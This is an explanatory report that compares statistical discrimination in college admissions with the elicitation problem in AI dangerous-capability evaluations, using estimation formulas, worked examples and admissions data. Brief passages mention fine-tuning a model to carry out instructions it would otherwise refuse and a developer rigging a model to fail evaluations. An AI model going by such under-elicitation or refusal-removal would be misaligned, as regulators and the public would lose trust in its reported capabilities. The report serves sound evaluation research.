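# Preparation and ability in test scores: statistical discrimination in admissions and elicitation in AI capability evaluations

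## How an admissions test and an AI capability evaluation work

In economics, statistical discrimination is unequal treatment that arises when someone judging people by imperfect scores also uses what they know about each person's group. College admissions are a common example. An entrance test measures ability and preparation together, so if one group of applicants prepares less than another, two equal scores may reflect quite different abilities. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities have a similar measurement problem. A model's score depends on the model and on how much work testers put into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform well.

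Suppose an able student at a small high school takes the SAT, one of the two standard American admissions tests, once and without practicing. The student spends too long on the early math questions, leaves several blank at the end, and scores 1250 out of 1600. With a month of practice and a second attempt, the student might have scored 1400, or might have scored 1260.

Now suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a computer network. They give it two sentences of instruction, let it read and write 100,000 tokens (fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word), and record a failure when the tokens run out. With better instructions and a hundred times as many tokens, the model might have got in, or it might have used the extra tokens without making progress. Someone must still use these low scores to decide whether to admit the student, and whether to release the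 model with ordinary safeguards or require stronger ones. How much of a low score comes from low ability, how much comes from poor preparation, and would better preparation have changed the decision?

In this report, ability is what a candidate, human or machine, could do under good conditions. Nobody observes it directly. Preparation is whatever raises a test score by fitting the candidate to the test, which means practice and retakes for the student and elicitation for the model. Readiness is what the candidate can do now, with the preparation it has had. The score is the result of one test on one occasion, so it reflects readiness plus some luck. Classification is the decision someone makes from the score. A student is admitted or rejected, and a model is placed below or above a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

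### What an admissions office does with a score

The SAT adds a mathematics score to a reading and writing score, for a total between 400 and 1600. The ACT is scored up to 36. Most American colleges no longer require either test. FairTest, an advocacy group that tracks admissions policy, counted 161 of 2,247 colleges that require a score for the 2026–27 cycle (Washington Times, 2026). The others are mostly test-optional, meaning applicants choose whether to send a score. However, many of the most selective colleges have gone back to requiring scores, and Columbia will be the last of the Ivy League to do so, for 2027–28, according to EdSurge's *College Admissions Testing is Returning to Mixed Reactions*.

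Dartmouth had 42,000 applicants for 2,400 places over two admissions years before the pandemic (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025, *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*). No score guarantees admission. Admissions officers consider the score alongside grades, courses, essays and recommendations, and in light of the applicant's surroundings. Dartmouth's dean of admissions, Coffin (2024), in *First Hand*, tells applicants that officers compare each score with the average at the applicant's own high school. A score below the average for Dartmouth's entering class can still count as high if it is several hundred points above the high school's average, and it then adds more to the application than a higher score from a school where nearly everyone scores well.

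Sacerdote and colleagues say that an SAT score of 1400 from a small rural high school where three-quarters of the students score 1200 or below is a much better sign than a 1400 from the typical Dartmouth applicant. The admissions office had an index for such comparisons from the College Board, which runs the SAT. The index combined the share of a school's students who go on to college with the incomes, crime rates, housing stability and adult education levels of the school's neighbourhood.

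So such an office already roughly corrects for the conditions in which a student earned a score. But a school average does not show whether a particular student practised. It can also count against an applicant, because the usual formula for estimating ability from an unreliable score pulls the estimate towards the group mean.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses scores more like a pass mark. Its dean of admissions, Stuart Schmill, said in a 2022 MIT News Q&A that his office does not prefer perfect scores and has no interest in scores beyond the point where, with other evidence, they help show that an applicant is prepared for MIT. The office is concerned about the coursework, since every first-year student must take, or test out of, two semesters of calculus and two of calculus-based physics.

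### What an AI evaluator does

An AI capability evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to measure what it can do in some area. The testers may work for the developer, a private evaluation group or a government. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, describes its mission in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are.

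Nine countries and the European Union have agreed on guidance for this work in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Testers first write down what they want to measure, for example the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The guidance calls this the measurement construct and treats it as something abstract that no test measures directly, much like ability as defined above. Next they pick tasks that bear on the construct and fix a protocol for wording the tasks, choosing settings and grading the answers. Then they run each task, preferably several times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

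A typical task is a capture-the-flag exercise in computer security. The model works inside an isolated computer system and succeeds if it finds and submits a hidden piece of text, the flag. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) includes the AI Security Institute's suite of 71 such exercises among its benchmarks. It also includes The Last Ones, a simulated network attack in 32 steps that gives partial credit for each step completed. A program can grade both kinds of exercise. For essays and medical advice, testers usually need a second model to mark answers against a rubric, and they should check its marking against human judgement.

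The meaning of a score also depends on how testers combine attempts. Averaging over five attempts measures the model's typical performance, while counting a task as solved if any of the five succeeds measures something closer to its best. Both methods are valid, but a reader who sees only "62%" cannot tell which one the testers used.

SAT scores are comparable because candidates sit the test under common rules. AI testers also keep their grading the same from model to model, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves them free to vary the prompts and settings when they want to find out what each model is capable of. If a prompt suits a model badly, testers learn little about what that model could do with a good one.

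### The forms of elicitation

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers most of the elicitation techniques in use. The one that takes the least effort is improving the prompt, the written instruction that the model receives. Besides stating the task, a better prompt might ask the model to split it into parts or to think about strategy before acting. Testers can also give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. They can have it produce several answers and keep the best.

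A more laborious method is to build a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. At each step, the scaffold passes the model's command to a computer, returns the result and prompts the model for the next one. Some scaffolds run several copies of the model that criticise one another's work.

All of this uses up tokens, and the evaluation stops the model when it reaches its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write on one task. McFadyen and colleagues count everything towards this budget, including the model's private reasoning. They estimate that published evaluations usually allow about 16,000 tokens per task on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and about a million on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Their own experiment allowed between 5 and 30 million. They compare a tight budget to examining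 a human expert under severe time pressure, which is roughly what happened to the student with the blank answers. A failure under such a budget may mean only that the run was too short, as the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* also points out.

Fine-tuning goes further than the other methods because it changes the model itself. The testers continue the model's training on a modest set of examples, which might show a model using tools correctly or carrying out instructions it would otherwise refuse. Fine-tuning is also the hardest method to describe as "preparation", because nobody has drawn a sharp line between bringing out an ability and teaching a new one. A few examples of the right answer format bring out an ability the model already had, but with enough examples it may learn something new, as a student does in a year of calculus lessons.

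METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to draw a workable line between spurious and real failures in guidelines from 2024. The guidelines are now mostly of historical interest, and some of what they asked for, such as letting a model reason in steps before it answers, has become an ordinary feature of commercial models. Their way of sorting failures is still useful. A failure is spurious if, for example, faulty code cuts off the end of the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. The guidelines told evaluators to fix the fault and run the task again, or even count the run as a success. A failure is real if, for example, the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should then try to fix the problem on a separate set of practice tasks, but if it recurs in the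 actual test, it counts as a failure.

Some failures fit neither description. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, a habit that would have helped it on a different task. METR called these failures tradeoffs and let evaluators choose how to treat them. For the student, marking answers in the wrong column would be a spurious failure, not knowing how to factor a quadratic would be a real one, and working so slowly and carefully that ten questions are left blank would be a tradeoff. METR acknowledged that the scheme was based on experience and educated guesses, and that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

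Preparation can also mislead by raising the score without improving the ability, as when a student has seen the exam paper beforehand or a model's training data included the test questions. Elicitation can do this unintentionally if testers keep adjusting a prompt until it happens to fit the particular questions they are using. To prevent this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the tasks into separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. Testers should not look at the final set until they have finished adjusting.

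### Two things a test can aim at

Someone who reads a score may want to know the candidate's readiness, which is what the candidate does now, or its ability, which is what it could do with preparation. A test that measures one well can be quite poor at measuring the other.

A college wants both preparation and ability. MIT's first-year students take calculus straight away, so an applicant with great ability but no algebra would soon struggle. But EdSurge also reports that Dartmouth, Yale and MIT defend their test requirements as a way to find hidden talent in underfunded high schools, and hidden talent is a matter of ability. How a college weighs the two presumably depends on how much it is willing to teach students after they arrive.

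A company that buys an AI service mostly cares about readiness. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the people who use evaluation reports. A buyer who wants a model to answer customers' letters needs to know how well it will do with the company's own prompts, tools and budget, not what a team of specialists could get out of it in a month. The test should still include some elicitation, because the buyer will surely do some too.

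An official who worries about misuse needs to know about a model's ability, because attackers will not stop at a basic prompt. METR gave this as a reason to measure what a model can do with some further work, since thieves might fine-tune a stolen model and the public will try countless prompts on a released one. (It also wanted to make it harder for a developer to rig a model to fail, which is a question of incentives.) Still, the official does not need to know the most that anyone could ever extract, because attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and how much computing they can pay for. McFadyen and colleagues therefore see a use for results at large budgets, which show what a well-funded group could do, and at small ones, which show what almost anybody could do.

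The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits developers who sign it to elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could manage and also matches the setting in which the developers expect people to use the model. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most of these evaluations.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's ability. Failure shows much less, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they got the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart allow that an evaluation could rule out misuse if the evaluators were reliably better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, but they think current evaluations fall well short of that.

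### How the two settings match

| | College admissions | AI capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | An applicant | A model |
| Test | The SAT or ACT | A set of tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises |
| Preparation | Practice papers, coaching, retakes | Prompts, tools, scaffolds, token budget, fine-tuning |
| Decision-maker | The admissions office | The developer or a regulator |
| Cut-off | No fixed score; depends on places, rivals and the rest of the file | A capability threshold |
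| Cost of underrating the candidate | An able applicant loses a place | The public faces a danger without the right safeguards |
| Cost of overrating the candidate | A student struggles, and someone else loses the place | The developer pays for safeguards it did not need, and users may lose access |

The two settings differ most in the row on underrating. When an admissions office misses an ability, the harm falls mainly on the applicant, who knows about the rejection and can often apply elsewhere. When an evaluator misses a dangerous ability, the model is not harmed and the developer may even benefit. The harm falls on members of the public, who took no part in the test and may never hear of it.

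For this reason AI evaluators may add a safety margin to allow for ability that the test may have missed. METR (2024) proposed one in its example protocol to cover improvements that the developer, or outsiders who had stolen the model, might make after the evaluation. An admissions office does something similar when it reads a 1250 generously because of the applicant's school, but it has a limited number of places and cannot be generous to everyone.

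## From a noisy score to an estimate of ability

An admissions officer who adjusts a 1250 upward because of the applicant's school has to decide how far to adjust it. Economists worked on a version of this problem in the 1970s and showed what an employer should conclude from a job applicant's test score.

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, compares an employer to a traveller in an unfamiliar town who can eat at the hotel or somewhere else. Looking into every restaurant would take too long. If the traveller thinks the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time, it makes sense to eat out as a rule, even though the hotel would sometimes have served the better dinner. Similarly, an employer who finds it expensive to investigate each applicant may use race or sex as a substitute for information about the person. The employer need not dislike anybody, whereas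 Gary Becker's older theory traced discrimination to a distaste for certain workers. Phelps did not claim to know how much real discrimination was statistical, but thought statistical discrimination was "no less damaging to its victims".

### The estimation formula

In Phelps's model, a score is the applicant's true ability plus a random error that averages zero. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the best estimate of ability as a weighted average:

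estimate = (1 − r) × group mean + r × score

Here r is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in ability. It equals the variance of ability divided by the variance of the scores. Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far candidates typically are from the average. If the test is perfect, r is 1 and the estimate is simply the score, but if the test is worthless, r is 0 and everyone's estimate is the group mean. The formula is exact when ability and error both follow the normal, bell-shaped curve.

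The estimate of a high scorer's ability is lower than the score because good luck is more common among high scorers than among everyone else. For low scorers, who are more likely to have had bad luck, the estimate is higher than the score.

In Phelps's model, if one group has a lower average ability, or the employer believes it does, its members get lower estimates than other people with the same scores. If the averages are equal but the test is less reliable for one group, that group's estimates stay closer to the average, which hurts its high scorers and helps its low scorers. Phelps spent more time on the reverse case, in which Black applicants' abilities vary more widely and the employer therefore trusts their scores more. Aigner and Cain found this assumption odd because the SAT predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white students.

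Aigner and Cain also disagreed with Phelps about what counts as discrimination. Phelps seemed to mean different pay for the same score, whereas they meant different average pay for groups with the same average ability. By their definition, an unreliable test need not discriminate if the employer hires everyone and sets each worker's pay equal to their estimated ability, because the high scorers' losses and the low scorers' gains cancel out.

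The gains and losses no longer cancel if the employer hires only high scorers. Aigner and Cain give an extreme example with two groups that have the same distribution of ability. The test measures ability perfectly in one group and not at all in the other, and the employer hires only people whose estimated ability is above average. Half of the first group is hired, and nobody from the second. Aigner and Cain thought this version described college admissions better than the labour market.

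### Preparation as a loss

Aigner and Cain's error term can stand for anything that separates a score from ability, including poor preparation. Suppose ability has a mean of 100 and an SD of 15 among all candidates, prepared or not. A prepared candidate's score is ability plus noise with an SD of 5. The variance is 225 for ability and 25 for noise, so the reliability is 225/250, or 0.90.

Unprepared candidates' scores have the same noise, but these candidates also lose an average of 10 points. The losses vary with an SD of 10, because an unfamiliar test hurts some people's scores a lot and others' hardly at all. This variation adds 100 to the variance of the scores and lowers their reliability to 225/350, or 0.643.

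An evaluator can easily correct for the average loss. Aigner and Cain call a constant bias inconsequential, because an employer who knows that a group scores ten points too low can add ten points. Variation in the loss is harder to correct for, because the evaluator does not know who lost two points and who lost twenty. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) proves the same for a college that looks at several parts of an application. A college that knows each group's average bias can cancel it completely but cannot in general correct for one group's information being noisier.

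An unprepared candidate with an ability of 120 who loses the average 10 points and has neither good nor bad luck on the day scores 110. An informed evaluator, who knows that the candidate is unprepared and how such losses vary, adds the 10 points back and applies the formula to get 0.357 × 100 + 0.643 × 120 = 112.9. A naive evaluator treats the candidate as prepared and gets 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 110 = 109. If the candidate had prepared, the score would have been 120 and the estimate 118. If candidates need an estimate of 115 to pass, this one passes only with preparation.

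The informed evaluator cannot tell this candidate, who has an ability of 120 and lost ten points, from someone with an ability of 110 who lost nothing. Both score 110, and about twice as many people have an ability of 110 as have 120. The informed evaluator gives both an estimate of 112.9. Adding ten points and treating the score as a prepared candidate's would give 118, which is the right estimate for this candidate but too high for the other.

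Estimates are even less equal for candidates with unusual losses. If two unprepared candidates both have an ability of 120, the informed evaluator gives an estimate of 119.3 to one who loses nothing and 106.4 to one who loses 20 points.

Preparation does not change the decision for most candidates. Ignoring random noise and assuming an average loss, it changes an informed evaluator's decision only for candidates with an ability between 116.7 and 123.3, about 7% of the total. With a naive evaluator, the range extends to 126.7 and includes nearly 10% of candidates. Noise and variation in the loss make these boundaries less sharp. When both are included, a candidate with an ability of 120 passes 75% of the time if prepared. If unprepared, the same candidate passes 38% of the time with an informed evaluator and 28% with a naive one.

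All this assumes that unprepared candidates are as able, on average, as prepared ones. If the unprepared candidates came from a school with an average ability of 95, and the evaluator used that as the group mean, the estimate for the candidate who scored 110 would fall from 112.9 to 111.1.

### When the cut is low

The informed evaluator's caution helps weak candidates. Suppose the cut is now 85, so most people pass, and an unprepared candidate with an ability of 80 scores 70.

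| Candidate | Score | Informed estimate | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 120, unprepared | 110 | 112.9 | 109 |
| Ability 120, prepared | 120 | 118 | 118 |
| Ability 80, unprepared | 70 | 87.1 | 73 |
| Ability 80, prepared | 80 | 82 | 82 |

The informed evaluator gives the low score little weight, so the estimate moves most of the way back to 100 and a candidate who should have failed passes. If the same candidate prepares, the score is more reliable and the candidate fails. Ignoring random noise, this happens to candidates with average losses and abilities between 76.7 and 83.3. With a naive evaluator, preparation still only helps, because it lets candidates with abilities between 83.3 and 93.3 pass when their unprepared scores would have been too low.

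In lending, *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) found a similar difference between high and low cuts. It used survey data on American households' assets, debts and income to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. About 93% of people who had studied beyond high school said they had paid, against 89% of the others. At every cut, the less educated people who did pay were less likely to score above it, even though the formula did not use education. Their finances already reflected the difference between the groups, so leaving education out did not help them.

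Reich then gave the lender more information about the less educated group only, including family structure and whether people had enough to eat. The average squared error of its predictions fell slightly, from 0.098 to 0.092. In many cases, the lender then approved more of the reliable payers and did better than if it had simply lowered the cutoff for that group. Reich warned that the extra information may help less when the cutoff is low. More accurate estimates are also more spread out, and when nearly everyone is above the cutoff, a wider spread pushes some people below it.

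### Selection rates for whole groups

In the example, 15.9% of each group has an ability above 115. An evaluator with a less reliable test passes too many or too few, depending on what the evaluator knows. Besides the informed and the naive evaluator, the table includes one who adds back the average loss but assumes unprepared scores are as reliable as prepared ones.

| Evaluator | Unprepared who pass at 115 | Unprepared who pass at 85 |
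|---|---|---|
| Informed | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| Corrects the average loss only | 18.7% | 81.3% |
| Naive | 7.7% | 63.9% |

All three evaluators pass 14.6% of prepared candidates at 115 and 85.4% at 85.

Garg and colleagues prove that the informed evaluator's pattern holds generally. If a college can take fewer than half of its applicants and knows how noisy its information is, it admits too few from the group it knows less about. The applicants it admits from that group are also weaker on average, because it has missed some of the strongest. In the example, unprepared candidates who pass at 115 have an average ability of 120.8, compared with 122.3 for prepared ones. The disadvantage in their model shrinks again for the most able applicants, whose estimates are high enough despite the noise. An unprepared candidate with an ability of 145 passes 97% of the time.

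Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, get the opposite result with an evaluator who ranks everyone by score and ignores group. They assume scores are unbiased on average but noisier for one group, which they call implicit variance. When fewer than half of the candidates can get in, the less noisy group is admitted at a lower rate. Noise spreads scores in both directions, so the noisier group has more than its share of very high scores, and this evaluator doesn't discount them for noise. When more than half get in, the noisier group is admitted at a lower rate because it also has more than its share of very low scores.

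The evaluator in the middle row of the table makes this mistake. It passes 18.7% of unprepared candidates at 115, a higher share than of prepared ones, and the unprepared candidates who pass have an average ability of only 117.3. Emelianov and colleagues show that requiring equal selection rates would raise the average quality of the people such an evaluator selects. It would not do so for an informed evaluator, which already chooses as well as its information allows.

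So it isn't enough to know that one group's scores are noisier. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022), in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, advise policymakers to find out what kind of decision-maker they are dealing with before imposing a rule. They also let candidates choose how much effort to make, which can overturn the result for informed evaluators as well. I suspect few admissions offices know how reliable their scores are for each group, though many know roughly how far the averages differ.

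### Whether more testing helps

Averaging scores from repeated sittings reduces only the noise that varies from one sitting to the next. If the unprepared candidate keeps retaking the test without practising, averaging removes the day-to-day luck but not the effect of the lack of preparation, which is the same every time. Even with unlimited sittings, reliability rises only from 0.643 to 0.692.

Adding a different kind of evidence helps more. Garg and colleagues model each part of an application as having its own independent error, and the college gives more weight to the parts with less error. Adding a set of school grades with an error SD of 10, unrelated to test preparation, raises reliability to 0.80 for unprepared candidates and 0.92 for prepared ones, which removes most of the gap between the groups.

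The same reasoning applies to dropping a test. If a college knows a lot about students from familiar high schools and little about other applicants, the test may be most useful for judging the others. But requiring a test shuts out people who cannot take it. Garg and colleagues find that dropping the test raises the disadvantaged group's share of places only if that group's access to the test is below a certain level. In their simulations based on data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved both the quality and the diversity of the class in some plausible cases and worsened both in others.

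A new test can also widen inequality between groups of equal ability. In *Access to Population-Level Signaling as a Source of Inequality*, Immorlica, Ligett and Ziani (2018) imagine two high schools with equally good students. One sends its students' grades to the university unchanged. The other sends only recommendations, and it recommends some students with poor grades along with those who have good grades. They call this population-level signaling because the school chooses one policy for all its students. The university knows the policy and accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified.

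Suppose that 35% of students are qualified and that grades are right 70% of the time. By the paper's formulas, the university accepts 44% of students from the school that reveals its grades and 52% from the strategic one. Adding a compulsory test that is also right 70% of the time widens the gap from 8 percentage points to 21. The university now accepts 23% of students from the school that reveals its grades, because it requires both a good grade and a good score. It accepts everyone with a good score from the strategic school, or 44%, because it cannot see which of them had poor grades.

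A sufficiently accurate test would close the gap. The gap can arise even if nobody practises, but Immorlica and colleagues expect practice to make it worse. If students at one school could retake the test until nearly all of them passed, the university would learn almost nothing from a pass at that school, while a fail would still count against students at the other.

### From applicants to AI models

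For an AI model, the loss is whatever the missing elicitation cost it, but the example needs a few changes before it fits.

The normal curve allows negative losses, so about one in six unprepared candidates in the example scores *higher* for not having prepared. Missing elicitation mostly lowers scores, though elicitation with a badly chosen prompt or tool can lower them too. Suppose instead that losses are never negative and small losses are the most common, with the average and the SD both still 10. Leaving luck aside, the best estimate for a model that scores 110 is then 115.3, compared with 113.8 under the normal curve. For a model that scores 135, it is about 138, compared with 131.

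The second comparison matters more. When losses are one-sided, an evaluator should no longer mark down a high score towards the average, except to allow for luck or leaked test questions. If a model has broken into a network, an evaluator has no reason to think that it probably can't. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, success sets a lower bound on ability.

A group whose test is less reliable can be at a disadvantage even when scores don't follow a normal curve. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) gives an example with a pass/fail test. Half of the men and half of the women are qualified, but 80% of the men who pass are qualified and only 60% of the women who pass are. An employer who wants to be at least two-thirds sure that each hire is qualified hires every man who passes and no women. If the employer needed to be only one-third sure, it would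 also hire all the women, including those who failed, since 40% of them are qualified, but it would still reject the men who failed. Many AI evaluations also record only success or failure on each task.

Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*, prove a more general result for employers who give each worker the most suitable task and pay whatever they expect the worker to produce. If employers have less informative evidence about one group, no employer pays that group more on average, and some pay it less. The proof uses Blackwell's theorem, under which better information never makes decisions worse on average if the decision-maker knows how to interpret it. An evaluator that knows how to interpret its tests therefore never does worse on average with a more informative one, however it weighs missed dangers against false alarms.

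The group mean is harder to estimate. A college can use data from thousands of past applicants, but the evaluator of a new AI model has to start from similar models and the trend across earlier ones, and that trend may have changed. Suppose the evaluator expects an ability of 100, but models of the new generation average 115. This mistake makes the estimate 5.4 points too low with poor elicitation, but only 1.5 points too low with good elicitation, because the evaluator then relies more on the score and less on the expected ability.

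The evaluator may not know the average loss either. A college could estimate it by comparing applicants who practised with similar ones who did not. For AI, someone would have to elicit comparable models much more thoroughly and measure how far their scores rose. Even then, the individual loss of the model under test would remain unknown. If the evaluator assumes an average loss of 10 and the true average is 20, its estimates are 6.4 points too low. So the average loss, which Aigner and Cain could call inconsequential, is a serious problem here. An AI evaluator is often closer to the naive evaluator than to the informed one, because running the same weak scaffold many more times does not show what a better scaffold would have achieved.

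The difference between high and low cuts carries over to capability thresholds, although these do not move to fill a fixed number of places. The effect of poor elicitation depends on whether the threshold is above or below the ability that evaluators expect. If they expect models to fall below it, poor elicitation leads an informed evaluator to miss some models that are above it. If they expected an average ability of 130 and the threshold was 115, a low score from a poorly elicited model would no longer be enough for them to conclude that it is below the threshold. A model with an ability of 110 would get an estimate of 117.1 with poor elicitation and 112 with good elicitation, so only good elicitation would put it below the threshold.

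A second evaluator can also catch what the first one missed. In *Statistical Discrimination in Stable Matchings*, Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022) study two colleges that judge the same students separately. They find that students in the noisier group are less likely to end up with no place, because one college's rejection is a weak predictor of the other's decision. In AI testing, two teams with different scaffolds would have a better chance of finding a dangerous ability than two teams with the same scaffold. They would also raise more false alarms if their errors could overstate ability as well as understate it.

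Aigner and Cain also extended the model to employers who dislike risk. Such an employer lowers an estimate to allow for the remaining uncertainty, so if two candidates have the same estimate, the one with the less reliable score loses out. Aigner and Cain doubted that this explained much, partly because a large firm can spread the risk over many workers. A regulator deciding about one powerful model can't spread the risk, and it should raise the estimate to allow for uncertainty instead of lowering it. Suppose that a model's estimated ability is 105 and the threshold is 115. In the original example, the chance that the model's true ability is above the threshold is about 2% if testers elicited it well and 13% if they did not. An evaluator who adds a safety margin to allow for this needs a much larger margin for the poorly elicited model, even though the estimate is the same.

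## What admissions data show about unprepared applicants

The example in the previous section assumed that poor preparation lowers a candidate's score by ten points on average. Nobody can measure that loss directly for real applicants, so researchers have instead measured how much scores rise when students prepare, and whether less prepared students earn better college grades than their scores predicted.

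### Coaching

Companies that sell SAT courses have advertised gains of 100 points or more. *Preparation for College Admission Exams* (2009), Derek Briggs's review of the evidence for American college counsellors, put the average effect of coaching at about 30 points on the SAT, most of it in math, and less than one point on the ACT. Coached students often improve by more than that between attempts, but so do uncoached students, who have also had some practice and a few more months of school. The effect of coaching is the difference between the two groups' gains.

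Luck can easily change a score by thirty points from one sitting to the next, but a gain of that size can still matter for admission. Briggs also reported that a substantial minority of admissions officials either used a cutoff score or thought such a gain could noticeably improve an applicant's chances.

Garg and colleagues cite the sociologists Espenshade and Radford's finding that 78% of high-income students use a test preparation service, compared with 8% of lower-income students. If a course raises each student's score by 30 points, that 70-percentage-point difference creates a gap of about 21 points between the two groups' average scores.

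### Equal scores and college grades

If preparation inflated the scores of well-off applicants, poorer students with the same scores would be more able and should earn better grades in college. In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in the records of 14,620 first-year students at several of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges (the Ivy League, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). The students entered between 2017 and 2023.

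The data did not show this pattern. The researchers compared students with an SAT score of 1400, adjusting for high school grades and other background. Students from less advantaged high schools had first-year averages 0.03 grade points lower than other students on a four-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Low-income students were 0.04 lower, and students who were the first in their families to attend college were 0.07 lower. The largest gap was 0.11, for students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups, which is close to the 0.1 grade points that an extra 100 SAT points predicts.

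These results are hard to reconcile with a large bias from test preparation, but they provide little evidence about a small one. A coaching gap of 21 points would amount to only 0.02 grade points, and any other disadvantage that continued into college could easily outweigh it.

The University of California examined its own records, and a university task force reported in 2020, in a passage that Garg and colleagues quote, that test scores were more predictive for students from underrepresented groups than for others. Aigner and Cain had believed the opposite about the SAT in the 1970s. Scores can track grades closely within a group and still be too low for all its members, so the finding does not show whether students from different groups with equal scores earn equal grades. The university later agreed to stop considering SAT and ACT scores to settle a lawsuit.

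How much a test adds to school grades depends on the college. At the Ivy-Plus colleges, students with a perfect SAT score earned first-year averages 0.43 points higher than students with a 1200, while a similarly large difference in high school grades predicted a gap of less than 0.1. But Elaine Allensworth, who studied students from Chicago's public schools, said that high school grades predicted college graduation better than ACT scores did (*SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools*, The Brown Daily Herald, 2024). Friedman and colleagues suggest that grade inflation may explain part of the contrast, because so many of the most selective colleges' applicants have averages close to 4.0. High school grades also partly reflect attendance, which may matter more for finishing college than for earning high grades at an Ivy-Plus college.

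The Ivy-Plus students had all been admitted, which complicates the comparison. Suppose a college readily accepts a poor applicant with a 1300 but accepts a rich applicant with the same score only if they have something extra, such as an impressive research project. The rich students who enrol with a 1300 will then be unusually strong for their score, so poor students with a 1300 will look worse beside them, even if the test underrated the poor students.

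The bias can also go the other way. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, found that Ivy-Plus colleges admit applicants from the richest 1% of families at higher rates than middle-class applicants with comparable scores, partly because the colleges favour the children of alumni. Having a parent who attended the college presumably does little to improve a student's grades. Friedman and colleagues adjust for alumni parents and athletic recruitment, but they cannot adjust for everything an admissions officer saw.

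### Why a score can be too low and still predict grades

Two applicants of equal ability might score 1250 and 1400 on the SAT because the first went to a school that taught algebra badly and the second went to a good school. In college, the first student's weak algebra makes calculus a struggle, and the student earns roughly the grades that a 1250 predicts. The score understates what this student could have done with good teaching, but it predicts the grades correctly because both depend on readiness.

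Now suppose the first student knew the algebra and lost 150 points by misjudging the time. Skill at pacing the SAT matters much less in a semester-long calculus course, so this student's grades should be higher than predicted. Comparing the grades of students with equal scores can therefore reveal a lack of test practice, but not a lack of schooling that also holds students back in college.

Even a lack of test practice can go unnoticed if the groups differ in average readiness. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.9, and average readiness is 100 in one group and 91 in another, which had worse schools. Suppose also that each member of the second group loses one point from lack of practice. For a student in the first group who scores 110, the formula from the previous section estimates readiness as 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 110 = 109. For a student in the second group with the same score, adding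 back the lost point gives 0.1 × 91 + 0.9 × 111, which is also 109. Students with equal scores will earn equal grades on average, so a researcher will find no bias, even though everyone in the second group scores a point lower than they would have with practice. With a reliability of 0.8, the same difference in readiness would conceal a loss of 2.25 points.

So the Ivy-Plus results are good evidence that colleges can use scores to predict first-year grades, but weak evidence about ability. *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?*, a blog post on Dartmouth's return to testing, describes SAT scores as a composite of talent, family resources, school quality and much else. It still favours using the tests if colleges recognise how much harder it is for some students to get a high score. Dartmouth does something close to this when it compares a score with the average at the applicant's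 high school.

### Better predictions and similar decisions

A test can greatly improve predictions of grades without doing much to improve the admitted class. In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) studied 13,092 applications to a two-year public policy master's degree at an American professional school. The applications came from nine admissions rounds between 2013 and 2024, when the school required the GRE, a standardized test for graduate applicants. They predicted grades in first-semester economics and statistics. Only 2,159 applicants enrolled, so the researchers had to estimate the grades the others would have earned, but the results were similar for enrolled students alone.

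Their model explained 18% of the variation in grades using undergraduate grades and measures of the strength of each applicant's college, and 35% when they added GRE scores. They then simulated two policies, each admitting the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted grades. The class chosen with GRE scores averaged 3.63, compared with 3.58 for the class chosen without them.

A short formula explains why the gain was so small. If grades and predictions both follow the normal curve, the gain in the class's average grade is

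gain = SD of grades × increase in correlation × selectivity factor

The correlation in the formula is between predicted and actual grades. The share of variation explained is the square of this correlation, so nearly doubling that share, from 18% to 35%, raises the correlation only from 0.43 to 0.59. The selectivity factor is 1.4 for a school that admits 20% of applicants and 2.1 for one that admits 5%, so the formula implies that a test is more useful to a more selective college.

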